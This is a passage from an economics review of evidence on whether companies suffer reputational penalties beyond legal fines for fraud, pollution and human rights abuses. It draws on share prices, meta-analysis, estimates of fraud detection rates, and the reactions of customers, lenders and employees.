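Armour and colleagues also restored, in stages, the cases they had removed. In the largest sample, with 80 cases, companies that had harmed customers or investors lost 1.32 percent, while those that had harmed outsiders gained 0.12 percent. The loss in the first group was significant on only one of their two statistical tests. Some weakening is expected, because the restored cases include leaks and unrelated news. The result for outsiders also calls for some caution, because with only 14 cases in the main sample,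 the researchers could easily have missed a real loss of 1 or even 2 percent.

Part of the loss might be profit from a practice that the firm had to give up, as in Peltzman's advertising cases. Armour and colleagues checked for this by comparing misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as selling unsuitable products, with misconduct that had not, such as failing to protect customers' confidential information. They found no significant difference in the reputational loss, which counts against the lost-profit explanation, though 26 cases is a small sample for this test.

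They also found that companies that paid larger penalties did not suffer larger reputational losses. Regulators set fines according to the seriousness of the offence, the profit made from it and the need to deter others, whereas customers and investors have the narrower concern of whether the firm will cheat them in future.

### Pollution

Pollution is a harder test for the theory because the harm can be severe, visible and widely reported. Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) studied 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. The figures here come from *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of their work. When the press first reported an allegation, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.69 percent over two days, almost exactly as much as in the British cases.

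But polluters faced much larger legal costs. The researchers had data on penalties for 148 cases. The average fine or damages award was $13.2 million, and the average bill for cleaning up or complying with the law was $93.6 million. Legal costs averaged 2.26 percent of a company's market value, while the average loss in share value was only 0.62 percent, so no loss was left to attribute to reputation.

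One possible reason the costs were larger than the loss is that investors had known about a polluted site for years before the press reported a case, and had already lowered the share price. Another is that news of a settlement can come as a relief to investors who had feared something worse. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation without the cases that the press first reported at settlement. This left about 20.5 percent of the loss as a possible reputational penalty, but that share was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the fraud cases that Karpoff and Lott had studied, the corresponding share was over 90 percent.

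Companies that later paid larger fines or damages for pollution suffered larger falls in their share prices. Neither the type of harm nor who brought the case made a difference. Investors seem to have estimated what the company would have to pay, since the type of harm should have mattered if they were reacting to how shocking the pollution was. The size of the clean-up bill also made no difference, which is harder to explain because it was usually the larger cost. Perhaps investors had already expected it.

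The sample ends in 2000, before social media and before ethical investing became common, and either might have increased the reputational penalty for polluting. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, replicated the original result, then applied the same analysis to more recent cases. Share prices fell less than in the original sample, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant. The result has now held in two periods, although the second study is not fully independent because Wehrly worked on both.

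### Accusations of human rights abuse

In the pollution studies, researchers had to estimate the legal penalties before they could measure the loss of reputation. Engelen and colleagues avoided this step by studying accusations that multinational companies from richer countries had been involved in human rights violations, such as modern slavery, in poorer ones. Investors had no legal penalties to expect in these cases, so any fall in the share price would have directly measured lost reputation.

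The accusations came from a database kept by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects them from campaign groups, the press and other sources. The researchers found 420 that major newspapers had covered, and had usable share prices for 225 of them. Some of the victims worked for the companies or their suppliers, but forced labourers differ from ordinary trading partners because they do not deal with the firm by choice and cannot punish it by leaving.

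Over the five days around the first newspaper report, the average abnormal return was −0.15 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers looked for slower reactions using weekly and monthly returns, and for earlier ones by starting from the date of a campaign group's report, but found no significant effect. Share prices did not fall significantly more when the accusation received more newspaper coverage, when a headline named the company, when a campaign group published a report, or when more people tweeted about the company.

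The one exception was coverage in the *Financial Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*, which was associated in the regressions with returns about 2 percentage points lower. Only 23 cases had such coverage, and their average return was −0.44 percent, which was not significant by itself. The researchers made so many comparisons that one or two could easily have looked significant by chance.

Because returns varied so much from case to case, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.7 percent to a gain of 0.4 percent. That range includes a small reputational penalty, but not one as large as the 2.31 percent in the British cases. Even a 0.7 percent loss would be $140 million for a company worth $20 billion, so the study cannot show that the accusations cost companies nothing.

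Engelen and colleagues found no difference in how share prices reacted to accusations made before and after June 2011, when the United Nations endorsed its principles on business and human rights. Many people had expected investors to react by now, because large funds increasingly say they care about human rights. Some investors may have sold their shares in disgust, but the price would hardly have moved if others who expected the same profits as before were willing to buy them.

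### How clear the news is

An accusation is weaker evidence than a regulator's finding, so investors may have ignored the human rights cases because they doubted the accusations or could not judge them. Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen (2018), in *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?*, give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They studied 345 cases of misconduct, ranging from accounting fraud and price fixing to pollution and human rights violations, that newspapers reported in Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium between 1995 and 2005. On average, share prices fell by 1.41 percent relative to the market over five days. This figure includes the effect of any fines that investors expected.

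The researchers read 937 articles from the first day of coverage and recorded what investors could have learned from them. Other things being equal, returns were about 3 percentage points lower when the misconduct took place in the company's home country, and about 3 points lower when the articles estimated its cost or scale. Returns were about 5 points lower when the news broke during an official investigation than when it broke at the end of a case. The amount of coverage made no significant difference.

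Investors also reacted more strongly when the press blamed the company itself, but only if fewer than about 40 percent of its directors were independent of management. Carberry and colleagues think investors expected boards with more independent directors to fix the problem. This fits the idea that a reputational penalty depends on what people expect the firm to do next.

These findings make the human rights result harder to interpret. The accusations concerned events far from the companies' home countries, and investors expected no legal penalty, so share prices might have barely moved even if the victims had been customers. The British comparison is more convincing on this point because a regulator had established the misconduct in every case, whether the victims were customers or outsiders.

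Carberry and colleagues did not directly compare harm to trading partners with harm to outsiders. They found that accounting fraud brought the largest falls in share prices, as the theory predicts, but those falls would include the reversal of earlier inflation. Their study therefore does little to confirm the pattern, but it adds the qualification that even misconduct that ought to worry trading partners may go largely unpunished if the news is vague.

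Two car scandals seem to contradict the pattern that companies lose more market value for harming customers than for harming outsiders. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The extra pollution mostly harmed outsiders, yet the company lost a large part of its market value within a week. General Motors had known for over a decade about faulty ignition switches, which investigators linked to 124 deaths. Many of the victims were presumably its customers or their passengers, yet its shares fell by only 1.8 percent over a week in April 2014 when the scandal was in the news.

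The comparison is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears. Volkswagen had also deceived its customers, and it faced recalls and legal claims over 11 million vehicles. The fault at General Motors was already public by April, so the share price had probably adjusted in part. Both figures combine reputational losses with legal costs. The Volkswagen case also shows that one act can both harm outsiders and deceive customers, so even customers who did not care about air pollution had reason to doubt the company's other claims.

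### What this leaves for the law

The legal penalty may be a small part of what a company loses when it cheats its trading partners, but nearly all of what it loses when it harms only outsiders. In the British cases, companies that had wronged customers or investors lost about eight times what they paid in fines and compensation. If harming outsiders causes no reputational loss, the law would have to make a company pay about eight times as much to impose the same total loss. The multiple is about 18 using Karpoff and Lott's figures. Neither number is precise enough to set fines by, but both suggest that a penalty large enough to deter fraud could be much too small to deter pollution.

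In the British cases, legal penalties did not offset the difference in reputational losses. Companies paid an average of 0.19 percent of their value for offences against outsiders, compared with 0.31 percent for offences against customers or investors. Fines were somewhat higher in the outsider cases, but no one in those cases received compensation, perhaps partly because the victims of money laundering are hard to identify.

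Brady and colleagues found that the average American environmental penalty had risen in amount but fallen as a share of companies' market value. An earlier version of the pollution research, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine's *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999), could explain very little of why some polluters paid more than others. Unpredictable penalties can still deter pollution if they are high enough on average. But if the penalty has little to do with the harm, a firm has no special reason to avoid the most harmful pollution.

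Even so, share prices can make legal penalties more effective. Investors mark down a polluter's shares when the allegation first appears, often long before the company pays anything, so its owners bear part of the cost early. This depends on investors believing that the authorities will act. Mirova therefore advises analysts who rate companies' environmental controversies to give more weight to enforcement than to public outrage.

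In the human rights cases, investors had no expected legal penalty to react to. Voluntary codes of conduct rely heavily on bad publicity costing companies money, and Engelen and colleagues conclude that this is not enough. They favour binding rules such as the directive the European Union adopted in 2024, which requires large companies to look for human rights risks in their operations and supply chains. Their results are good evidence against relying on publicity alone, but they cannot show whether the directive will do better. That will depend on whether anyone enforces it, particularly when the victims live in another country and have little money to pursue a claim.

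## How far the stock-price estimates can be trusted

Most of the evidence that reputational penalties are large comes from share prices, including the estimate that accounting fraud costs a company over 7.5 times as much in lost reputation as in fines and settlements. Such estimates could be too high, because researchers may publish the studies that find large losses and abandon the rest, and because the residual method counts any loss they fail to subtract as lost reputation.

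### Missing results

A researcher who finds that share prices barely moved after a set of frauds came to light may have trouble publishing the result, or may never write it up. Event studies also allow a lot of choice, so someone who measures returns over one, three and eleven days can report whichever period shows the clearest fall. If enough researchers do this, the average published loss will be too large because of publication bias, even though every number is correct.

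To look for it, de Batz and Kočenda (2023) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Financial Crime and Punishment*, which the *Journal of Economic Surveys* published in 2024. They went through 862 papers and kept 111 that measured daily share-price reactions to news of intentional financial crimes such as false accounts and insider trading. These papers contained 480 estimates and covered about 32,500 cases in 17 countries, though some cases may appear in more than one paper. Nearly two-thirds of the estimates came from the United States.

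Publication bias leaves a pattern in the results. Suppose the true average fall in stock price is 1 percent. Studies of thousands of cases should all find a fall close to that. The estimates from small studies should vary more, but in both directions, with some showing a fall of 4 percent and others a gain of 2 percent. On a graph of results against precision, the estimates should form a symmetrical funnel. If the gains are missing, researchers have probably left them unpublished.

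The funnel plot of the estimates is heavily skewed towards losses, especially for studies that used unusual event windows. The number of results also jumps at the thresholds for statistical significance, which suggests that researchers or journals favoured results that passed them.

To estimate the loss without the bias, de Batz and Kočenda fitted a line through the results:

reported return = b₀ + b₁ × standard error.

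The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. If there is no bias, imprecise studies find the same average loss as precise ones, and b₁ is zero. b₀ is the return the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. If b₀ is −0.5 and b₁ is −1.6, which are close to the values they found, a study with a standard error of 0.8 would on average report a fall of about 1.8 percent a day, although the true fall was 0.5 percent. They repeated the correction with several other methods and averaged the results.

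| Average abnormal return (percent) | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Per day, all financial crimes | −1.8 | −0.5 |
| Per day, accounting fraud only | −2.9 | −0.95 |
| Per day, United States only | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| Whole event window, all financial crimes | −4.8 | −1.3 or −2.1 |

The last row has two corrected figures because de Batz and Kočenda calculated the corrected loss in two ways. Correcting the returns for the whole window gives a loss of 1.3 percent. Multiplying the corrected daily loss by four, the average number of days in a window, gives 2.1 percent. The second method probably overstates the loss, since applying it to the uncorrected daily figure would give 7.2 percent instead of 4.8.

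They conclude that published losses are more than three times too large. That is true of the daily figures and the direct correction, but the fall from 4.8 to 2.1 percent is a factor of only 2.3.

The funnel could be lopsided even if researchers published every result. A serious fraud lowers share prices more than a minor one, and probably makes the falls vary more from company to company, so studies of serious frauds would report both larger losses and larger standard errors. When De Batz and Kočenda controlled for 22 characteristics of the studies, including the country and whether they covered only accounting fraud, b₁ shrank only from −1.6 to −1.4. This makes that explanation less likely, but the size of the frauds was not among the characteristics.

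The size of the correction also depends on which studies one trusts. When de Batz and Kočenda gave priority to studies that used more rigorous methods and appeared in better journals, the corrected loss rose to as much as 1.4 percent a day. For accounting fraud, the corrected loss was 2.3 percent, not far below the published 2.9. But the preference for striking results may be strongest in good journals. The published losses are probably too large, though a reader who trusts the better studies would cut them by much less than two-thirds.

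### Why 7.5 cannot simply be divided by three

The meta-analysis corrects the whole fall in the share price, so its correction can't simply be applied to the reputational penalty, which is what remains after subtracting other losses. If the published total for Karpoff and colleagues' 384 cases is three times too large, the actual loss was about $51 billion instead of $152.5 billion. Legal penalties and the reversal of inflated prices already add up to $51 billion, so nothing would be left for reputation. Dividing only the reputational penalty by three would instead leave it at about 2.5 times the legal penalty.

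Neither answer is justified, because publication bias comes from choosing among results, and Karpoff and colleagues had less room to choose. They started from every federal enforcement action of its kind over 25 years, so they could not drop a group of cases in which share prices had not fallen, although they did have to leave out companies without the necessary data. The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about reputation in particular, since only 9 percent of its estimates came from studies that tried to separate reputational losses from other losses.

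Even a complete list of enforcement actions would omit some frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) point out in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that the SEC may lack the budget to pursue every case. If it tends to choose frauds that cost investors a lot, the average loss in those cases will exceed the loss from a typical exposed fraud. Private lawsuits have a similar problem, because specialist law firms look for something to sue over whenever a share price drops sharply.

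Other data problems make the losses look too small. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, gathered 1,099 SEC cases by hand to check four popular databases for biases. They noted that investors learn of misconduct through a complex sequence of events. A study that begins with the regulator's charges will miss the share-price fall at the first sign of trouble, and that fall averaged 25 percent in the accounting cases. This may be one reason the average published loss in the meta-analysis is only 4.8 percent.

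### What else the residual may contain

Even if the fall in the share price is measured correctly, some of it may reflect the loss of profits from cheating. Suppose a juice maker saves $2 million a year by using fake concentrate, and investors, who attribute the saving to good management, expect it to last forever. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected saving adds $20 million to the company's value. When the fraud comes out, the company has to buy real juice and the $20 million disappears, even if every customer stays. The residual method would count that loss as a reputational penalty.

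This is mainly a problem for studies of fraud against customers, since lying in the accounts does not make a product cheaper to produce. Armour and colleagues' British cases are somewhat reassuring, because the losses were similar whether or not the misconduct had raised profits. Data breaches provide another check, because a company does not profit when hackers steal its data, although it may have saved money on security. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) found in *Hacking Corporate Reputations* that the loss of reputation after unexpected breaches reduced the value of companies' shares and brands. But a breach raises doubts about a company's competence more than its honesty, so the result may not apply to fraud.

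Investors may also expect larger penalties than the company ends up paying. The residual method subtracts the actual penalties, on the assumption that investors guessed them correctly on average. If investors expected more, the method counts the excess as lost reputation. This could explain the whole reputational penalty in the accounting cases only if investors had expected penalties about 8.5 times as large as the actual ones.

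Karpoff and colleagues reply that few companies in their sample offended again, so investors had little reason to expect further cases. They also think their figures overstate what companies paid, because they did not reduce the penalties for tax relief or for the delay, typically more than two years, between the first and last regulatory announcements. Later share prices also support them. If investors had been too fearful at the start, prices should have recovered as the cases went on, but almost every kind of later announcement brought a further fall.

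News of a fraud may also show investors that a company's managers are bad at their jobs, or that its business is weaker than it seemed. Its share price would then fall even if customers, suppliers and lenders kept dealing with it on the same terms.

Karpoff and colleagues' main answer is that reputational losses were no smaller among the companies that survived. But they also found that lost reputation made up a larger share of the loss at companies whose shares had risen most during the fraud, which leaves room for doubt. They interpret the rise as a sign of how serious the fraud was, but it could also reflect investors' hopes of growth that the correction for inflated prices did not fully remove. Karpoff and colleagues cite a model by Kedia and Philippon in which a company with false accounts also invests too much, so exposure reveals that it has fewer good opportunities than investors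 thought.

These explanations have different implications for deterrence. Fear of a large fine discourages fraud just as fear of losing customers does, but the deterrence from a fine comes from the law. Losing the profits of a fraud only returns a company to where it would have been had it stayed honest. Bad news about the business is not much of a deterrent, because an honest company would have had to report it anyway.

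### Lawsuits and admired companies

Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017), in *How Much Do Corporate Defendants Really Lose?*, studied 83,260 lawsuits in American federal courts. They concluded that media coverage, the expectation of further lawsuits, the defendant's willingness to settle and factors that earlier researchers had identified explained defendants' loss in market value better than damage to reputation did, except in securities cases, which typically accuse a company of misleading its investors. Several indirect measures of lost reputation supported this conclusion.

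The result is a good reason not to treat every fall in a share price after a lawsuit as a loss of trust. It casts less doubt on the estimates for accounting fraud, which belongs to the category Haslem and colleagues found to be an exception. An effect of media coverage may also be an effect of reputation, because customers and suppliers often learn of misconduct from the media. If prices fall further when a lawsuit gets more coverage, the reason may be that more of the company's trading partners have heard about it.

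The expectation of further lawsuits is a clearer alternative explanation because lawsuits are a legal cost rather than a reputational one. But it cannot easily account for the large losses in the British cases, where investors had little reason to expect any lawsuits.

Another way to avoid the residual method is to ask people what they think of a company. *Fortune* magazine's "Most Admired Companies" list uses surveys of people who follow business closely. Antonis Kartapanis and Christopher Yust of Texas A&M University used the list to study the effects of investor lawsuits, according to Mays Business School's *Understanding the Real Impact of Securities Litigation on Corporate Reputation* (2025). Their sample was 229 admired companies that were sued between 1995 and 2012, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Lawsuits*.

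Companies suffered significant reputational damage when a suit had merit, meaning there was good reason to infer fraud and the case settled for a substantial sum. More than 70 percent of such suits fail this test because courts dismiss them or companies settle them for small amounts, and those suits had no lasting effect. The researchers conclude that the damage comes from the fraud, which the lawsuit only reveals.

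This approach doesn't require estimates of fines or inflated share prices, but it measures admiration rather than how much money the companies lost. It does suggest that informed people can distinguish a well-founded accusation from a weak one. If they couldn't, honest companies would suffer almost as much as dishonest ones, and reputation would give them less reason to stay honest.

### From penalty to deterrence

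Karpoff and colleagues estimate that companies caught by regulators lost $3.08 for each dollar by which they had inflated their market value, in addition to that dollar. How much the prospect of such a loss deters fraud depends on the chance of exposure.

*The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2023) estimates a 3.5 percent chance that regulators will eventually punish a company for misreporting. At that rate, the expected loss is only about 11 cents. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about one fraud in three is discovered, which would make the expected loss about $1.03.

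Owners keep each inflated dollar if the fraud stays hidden, and they profit on average when the chance of exposure is below about 25 percent. At a 3.5 percent chance, they gain an average of 86 cents per inflated dollar, while at a one in three chance they lose 36 cents. Whether reputational and legal penalties together make accounting fraud unprofitable on average therefore depends on which estimate of the chance of exposure is closer to the truth.

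Whether the loss deters fraud also depends on how much of the residual is lost reputation. If half of it is bad news that would have come out anyway, the extra loss from exposure falls from $3.08 to about $1.72. Fraud would then pay at any chance of exposure below about 37 percent, so a one in three chance would not deter it.

### Why the estimates of detection differ

Dyck and colleagues based their estimate on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to miss anything. Journalists also had good reason to examine these companies closely, as did investors who bet on falling share prices. The researchers looked for frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with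 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million.

They assumed that Andersen's clients had been as honest as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all their frauds. If, for example, frauds came to light at 9 percent of former Andersen clients but only 3 percent of other companies, then under these assumptions 9 percent of all companies would have been committing fraud, and normal scrutiny would have exposed a third of them.

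The evidence that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies is fairly good. They had shown no more signs of fraud between 1998 and 2000, and the two groups again had similar rates of exposure between 2004 and 2006. But the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so the true chance of exposure is likely to be lower than one in three.

The estimates ranged from 29 percent for frauds that auditors helped expose to 52 percent for cases that led to an SEC accounting enforcement release. The main estimate of 33 percent combines the auditor cases with corrections to published accounts, because new auditors were best placed to find these problems. Its margin of error runs from 24 to 45 percent, and at 24 percent fraud would roughly break even.

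Alawadhi and colleagues instead used past enforcement cases to build a statistical model that predicts which companies are misreporting. They estimate that in an average year, 22.3 percent of listed companies are misreporting in ways regulators could punish. Because the average violation lasts 3.1 years, about 7.2 percent of companies must start misreporting each year. If regulators eventually punish 3.5 percent of those, each year's new violations lead to punishment for about one listed company in 400.

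That last figure is plausible, since Karpoff and colleagues had counted enforcement actions against about one in 300 listed companies a year. The number of undiscovered violations is much harder to check. If only half as many companies were misreporting as the model estimates, the chance of punishment would be 7 percent instead of 3.5.

The two estimates differ so much partly because they count different outcomes. Dyck and colleagues count a fraud as caught when it comes to light, whoever finds it, while Alawadhi and colleagues count only cases that end in a regulator's sanction. Many frauds come to light without a sanction. Dyck and colleagues note that between 2001 and 2014 the SEC issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, compared with 220 class actions by investors.

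The studies also cover different companies. Dyck and colleagues' main estimate covers only large ones, which have more analysts watching them and more money to attract lawyers. They estimate that a securities fraud has a 47 percent chance of leading to a class action at these companies, but a 29 percent chance at smaller ones. Alawadhi and colleagues' sample includes small companies, and their model may count violations too minor for anyone to pursue.

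The expected loss probably lies between 11 cents and $1.03, which is too wide a range to show whether the average fraud is profitable. The lower figure, $3.08 multiplied by 3.5 percent, is too low because trading partners can react as soon as they hear of a fraud, whether or not a regulator ever acts. The higher figure, $3.08 multiplied by one third, is too high because the $3.08 comes from cases that regulators thought worth pursuing, and a company that corrects its accounts without attracting a regulator probably loses less.

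Fraud can be expensive even if it stays hidden. Dyck and colleagues give the example of Olympus, a Japanese company that concealed a $730 million loss for 20 years, partly through bad acquisitions that cost it $300 million. Employees who know about a fraud may also leave or demand more money to stay. These costs give owners another reason to prefer honesty, but managers may not share that preference. Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, used corrections to companies' accounts to estimate what a chief executive can expect to lose by misleading investors, and found that the expected loss was low. According to Dyck and colleagues, her model implies that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts, with only a 6 percent chance of detection.

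These detection rates cover only frauds that people chose to commit. Managers who thought they would be caught were more likely to stay honest, and the data do not include their decisions. Reputation may therefore prevent many easily discovered frauds, even if most of the frauds that still happen remain hidden. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of large American companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005, so many managers were evidently not deterred.

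## Business records after exposure: who withdraws and for how long

Sales figures, loan contracts and job histories show whether customers, lenders and staff withdraw from a company after a fraud, as investors predict. They also help to distinguish lost trust from bad news about the business.

### Customers and suppliers

Johnson, Xie and Yi (2014), in *Corporate fraud and the value of reputations in the product market*, tracked yearly sales by companies accused of fraud to their large customers. They started with 2,645 investor lawsuits from 1996 to 2009, according to a summary by the CFA Institute, and ended with 168 accused companies. They matched each one with a company in the same industry that also had a large customer, was about the same size, and had a similar return on assets in the year before the lawsuit.

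The accused companies lost business from their large customers, which cut the value of the average company by $104 million. Higher selling, general and administrative costs cut it by $138 million. Fines averaged $1.89 million and settlements with investors $11.72 million. The lost sales alone cost over seven times as much as the fines and settlements combined, which is close to the ratio that Karpoff and colleagues derived from share prices. The samples and methods differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that investors were right to expect a serious loss of business.

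The estimates may be too high. General and administrative costs include legal and accounting fees, which a company incurs after a fraud even if every customer stays. A company that falsified its accounts may also have reported sales it never made, and those would disappear from its records once it began reporting accurately. False profit figures could also distort the matching by pairing a struggling company with a healthy one.

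Large customers seem to react more than small ones. *The economic consequences of financial fraud* (Xin, Zhou and Hu, 2018) examines 294 cases from 2004 to 2012 in which Chinese regulators penalised companies for fraud. In the three years after the penalty, sales fell by 11.9 to 17.1 percent relative to other companies, but sales to the five largest customers fell by 43.9 to 55.1 percent, so the remaining customers must have cut their purchases much less. A large buyer loses more if a supplier is dishonest, so it has more reason to follow the news and look for another supplier.

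Leaving can be expensive for the customer. In Johnson and colleagues' sample, the large customers' share prices fell when investors sued the supplier. A customer with no other supplier may have to stay, as governments sometimes do with defence contractors.

Suppliers may end up better off after a major customer's fraud is exposed. *The Dark Side of Stakeholder Influence* found that such suppliers had faster sales growth over the next ten years than a control group and were more likely to survive. The paper's explanation is that powerful customers had pushed suppliers into developing products tailored to those customers. When the customer lost bargaining power, the suppliers tried newer and riskier ideas.

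### Lenders

Loan contracts record what a lender demanded and when. *Corporate Misreporting and Bank Loan Contracting* (Graham, Li and Qiu, 2007) covers 2,451 loans to 237 American companies that corrected their published accounts between January 1997 and June 2002, with 1,568 loans taken out before the correction and 883 after it.

Before the correction, the average company paid interest 1.41 percentage points above LIBOR, the rate at which banks lent to each other. Graham and colleagues estimate that the correction added about 0.65 points, after controlling for the company's size, debts and profits, the type of loan, and the state of the economy. The average loan made after the correction was $404 million, so the increase comes to $2.6 million a year if the company borrows the full amount, or about half that if it borrows only half.

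Graham and colleagues report that the margin rose by 43 percent for companies not accused of fraud and 69 percent for those that were. Both figures are too low because they treat changes in the logarithm of the margin as percentage changes, which works only for small changes. Converted exactly, the results imply an increase of about 53 percent for companies not accused of fraud and a doubling for those that were. Only about 8 percent of the companies faced fraud charges, so the estimate for that group is based on roughly 19 companies.

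Banks also tightened other terms. Loans ran for about 37 months instead of 45, and companies more often had to pledge collateral. The average loan had 7.6 covenants (conditions such as limits on dividends), up from 6.9. The number of lenders per loan fell from 8.5 to 6.5, perhaps because a small group can watch a borrower more closely.

Graham and colleagues found that the extra interest did not differ significantly between loans made in the first year after the correction and loans made in any of the next four. They also found some evidence that rates had begun to rise before the announcement, and they suspect that banks already knew something was wrong.

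The figures cover only companies that could still borrow. After the correction, the number of loans fell by about half among the smaller companies in the sample and by about 20 percent among the larger ones. Some of the fall reflects the shorter period covered after the correction, but that should have affected both groups. The main harm to small companies may have been failing to get a loan at all.

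Graham and colleagues used analysts' profit forecasts to separate lost trust from bad news. If a correction only shows that a company earns less than people thought, analysts should lower their forecasts but agree about as much as before. If it makes them doubt the company's figures in general, their forecasts should spread out. Margins rose more at companies where forecasts spread out, and uncertainty accounted for a quarter to a half of the total increase at those companies, depending on the method.

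Graham and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It probably understates the reputational penalty, because they count any profits lost when customers leave as part of the bad news. But it supports the suspicion that a good part of the loss attributed to reputation under the residual method comes from investors correcting expectations that had been too high.

### Repeated scandals

A scandal may do less damage to a company that has already lost people's trust. *When scandal doesn't hurt enough*, by Akimov, Morita and Omura, covers 895 scandals at 319 Japanese companies between 1995 and 2018. Profitability fell soon after a scandal, which they attribute to customers leaving, but the effect weakened as a company had more scandals.

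Customers may lose interest, have few alternatives or come to regard misconduct as normal. Those who remain after one scandal are also likely to be the ones who mind least or cannot leave, so a second scandal would drive away fewer of them. However, profitability is an indirect measure of what customers do, since it also falls when a company pays fines or recalls a product.

Investors showed the opposite pattern. They did not require a much higher return on a company's shares after a single scandal, but they did after several within a fairly short time. This fits Cripps and colleagues' point that a single lapse does little harm to an excellent record.

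Two things may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the American accounting cases, in which share prices fell sharply at the first bad news. A share price falls when investors expect lower profits, even if they require the same return as before. The Japanese scandals were also of many kinds, and investors would have learned less about a company's accounts from most of them than from an accounting fraud.

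Akimov and colleagues add that many Japanese companies rely heavily on debt, so a higher cost of equity makes little difference to them. Relying on debt would protect these companies less if Japanese banks reacted as American banks did.

### Employees

A disgraced company's name stays on its employees' CVs, which gives them a selfish reason to leave. Mark DesJardine of Dartmouth and Forrest Briscoe of Cornell used LinkedIn job histories to study departures from 735 large American companies between 2013 and 2020, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds*. They looked at misconduct that had harmed people other than shareholders and had led a regulator to penalise the company.

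*Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* reported in January 2026 that penalties worth 5 percent of a company's annual revenue were associated with a 3.93 percent rise in staff turnover. A company that normally lost 1,000 people a year would lose about 39 more. The increase was over 10 percent when the company had committed a new type of violation or had broken the law in more states.

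People left at all levels of seniority and tended to join companies with cleaner records. Briscoe acknowledges that job histories do not show why people left. But ratings for culture and values on Glassdoor, where employees review their employers, fell at the same time, which makes it more likely that they left because of the misconduct.

The cost to the company was modest. The Tuck School of Business puts it at up to $10 million for a representative company, assuming that replacing a worker costs a year's salary. The accompanying penalties would have been $500 million at a company with $10 billion in revenue.

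Even so, employees might give outsiders some protection that customers do not. A polluter's customers can keep using its products without embarrassment, while its engineers may have to explain in job interviews why they worked there. The study's 3.93 percent figure combines violations ranging from environmental damage to fraud, so it cannot show how many people would leave over pollution alone.

### What companies spend to recover

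Companies often try to win trust back. Akey and colleagues studied how companies responded to data breaches and to 2,700 other events that had damaged a company's reputation. In the four years after a breach, the average company gave $0.7 million to $1.49 million more to charity each year than unaffected companies. After the other events, it gave $0.98 million to $1.85 million more. Donations to candidates by companies' political action committees rose by $100,000 to $250,000 in the next election cycle.

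Companies did not spend more on advertising. This fits poorly with Klein and Leffler's idea of advertising as collateral, although charitable giving could serve the same purpose if customers notice it.

The spending varied with whose trust the company needed. Companies raised annual pay by $600 to $1,200 per employee, but only after breaches that exposed employees' records. Companies with large government contracts increased their political donations more than others. Akey and colleagues report in the 2026 journal version that businesses that sell directly to consumers, such as travel and telecommunications companies, put more into social responsibility.

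None of this restored companies' value quickly. For up to five years after a breach or another damaging event, the stock market valued the companies at a lower multiple of their assets. Their shares had fallen by 1 to 1.5 percent when the news came out, a loss of at least $100 million for a company worth $10 billion. If an extra $1.5 million a year for charity could reverse that loss, companies would have little reason to fear damage to their reputations.

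Andrews (2014), in *Ed deHaan*, reports more encouraging research, in which companies with tarnished reputations regained their value by making broad efforts to earn goodwill. But companies choose whether to make such efforts, and those that do may also be the ones that fixed the original problem, which may be why customers came back.

### Managers who lose their jobs and advisers who find new ones

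The people responsible for a fraud have their own reputations to lose. In *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin traced all 2,206 people whom American authorities identified as responsible in 788 cases of false accounts between 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 percent had lost their jobs. Enforcement often takes years, so some would have left anyway, but companies explicitly fired most of them. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs if the fraud had cost shareholders a lot or if the company was well governed. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges, and jail sentences averaged 4.3 years.

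Losing a job is a weaker penalty when the offender can easily find another. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used the career records of about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. In the year after their misconduct came to light, 48 percent of offenders left their firm, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of the offenders who left found another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52 percent for other departing advisers. About three-quarters of offenders were therefore still working as advisers.

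Advisers who committed misconduct spent longer out of work than other advisers, and those who found a new job took a pay cut of about 10 percent. Their new employers tended to have more advisers with misconduct records, and firms that hired many such people were also less likely to fire someone for a new offence. Offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

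Egan and colleagues checked whether the advisers who changed jobs were unusual by also looking at firms that had closed, where every adviser had to find a new job whatever their record. The results were similar.

These advisers could not shed their records by changing employers, because the industry's regulator publishes each adviser's job history and disciplinary record on a free website. Reputation still fails to remove many offenders, and Egan and colleagues think this is because some clients do not know that the records exist or cannot interpret them. About one adviser in seven had a misconduct record at UBS Financial Services, which advises ordinary households, compared with one in seventy at UBS Securities, a sister company that probably deals mostly with institutions.

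Employers also punished women more harshly than men. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru 2019) reports that 55 percent of women lost their jobs after misconduct, compared with 46 percent of men, even though the women's misconduct usually cost the firm less. Half of the men then found new work in the industry, but only a third of the women did. Firms with equal numbers of male and female executives had no such gap in dismissals.

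### When the manager decides and the firm pays

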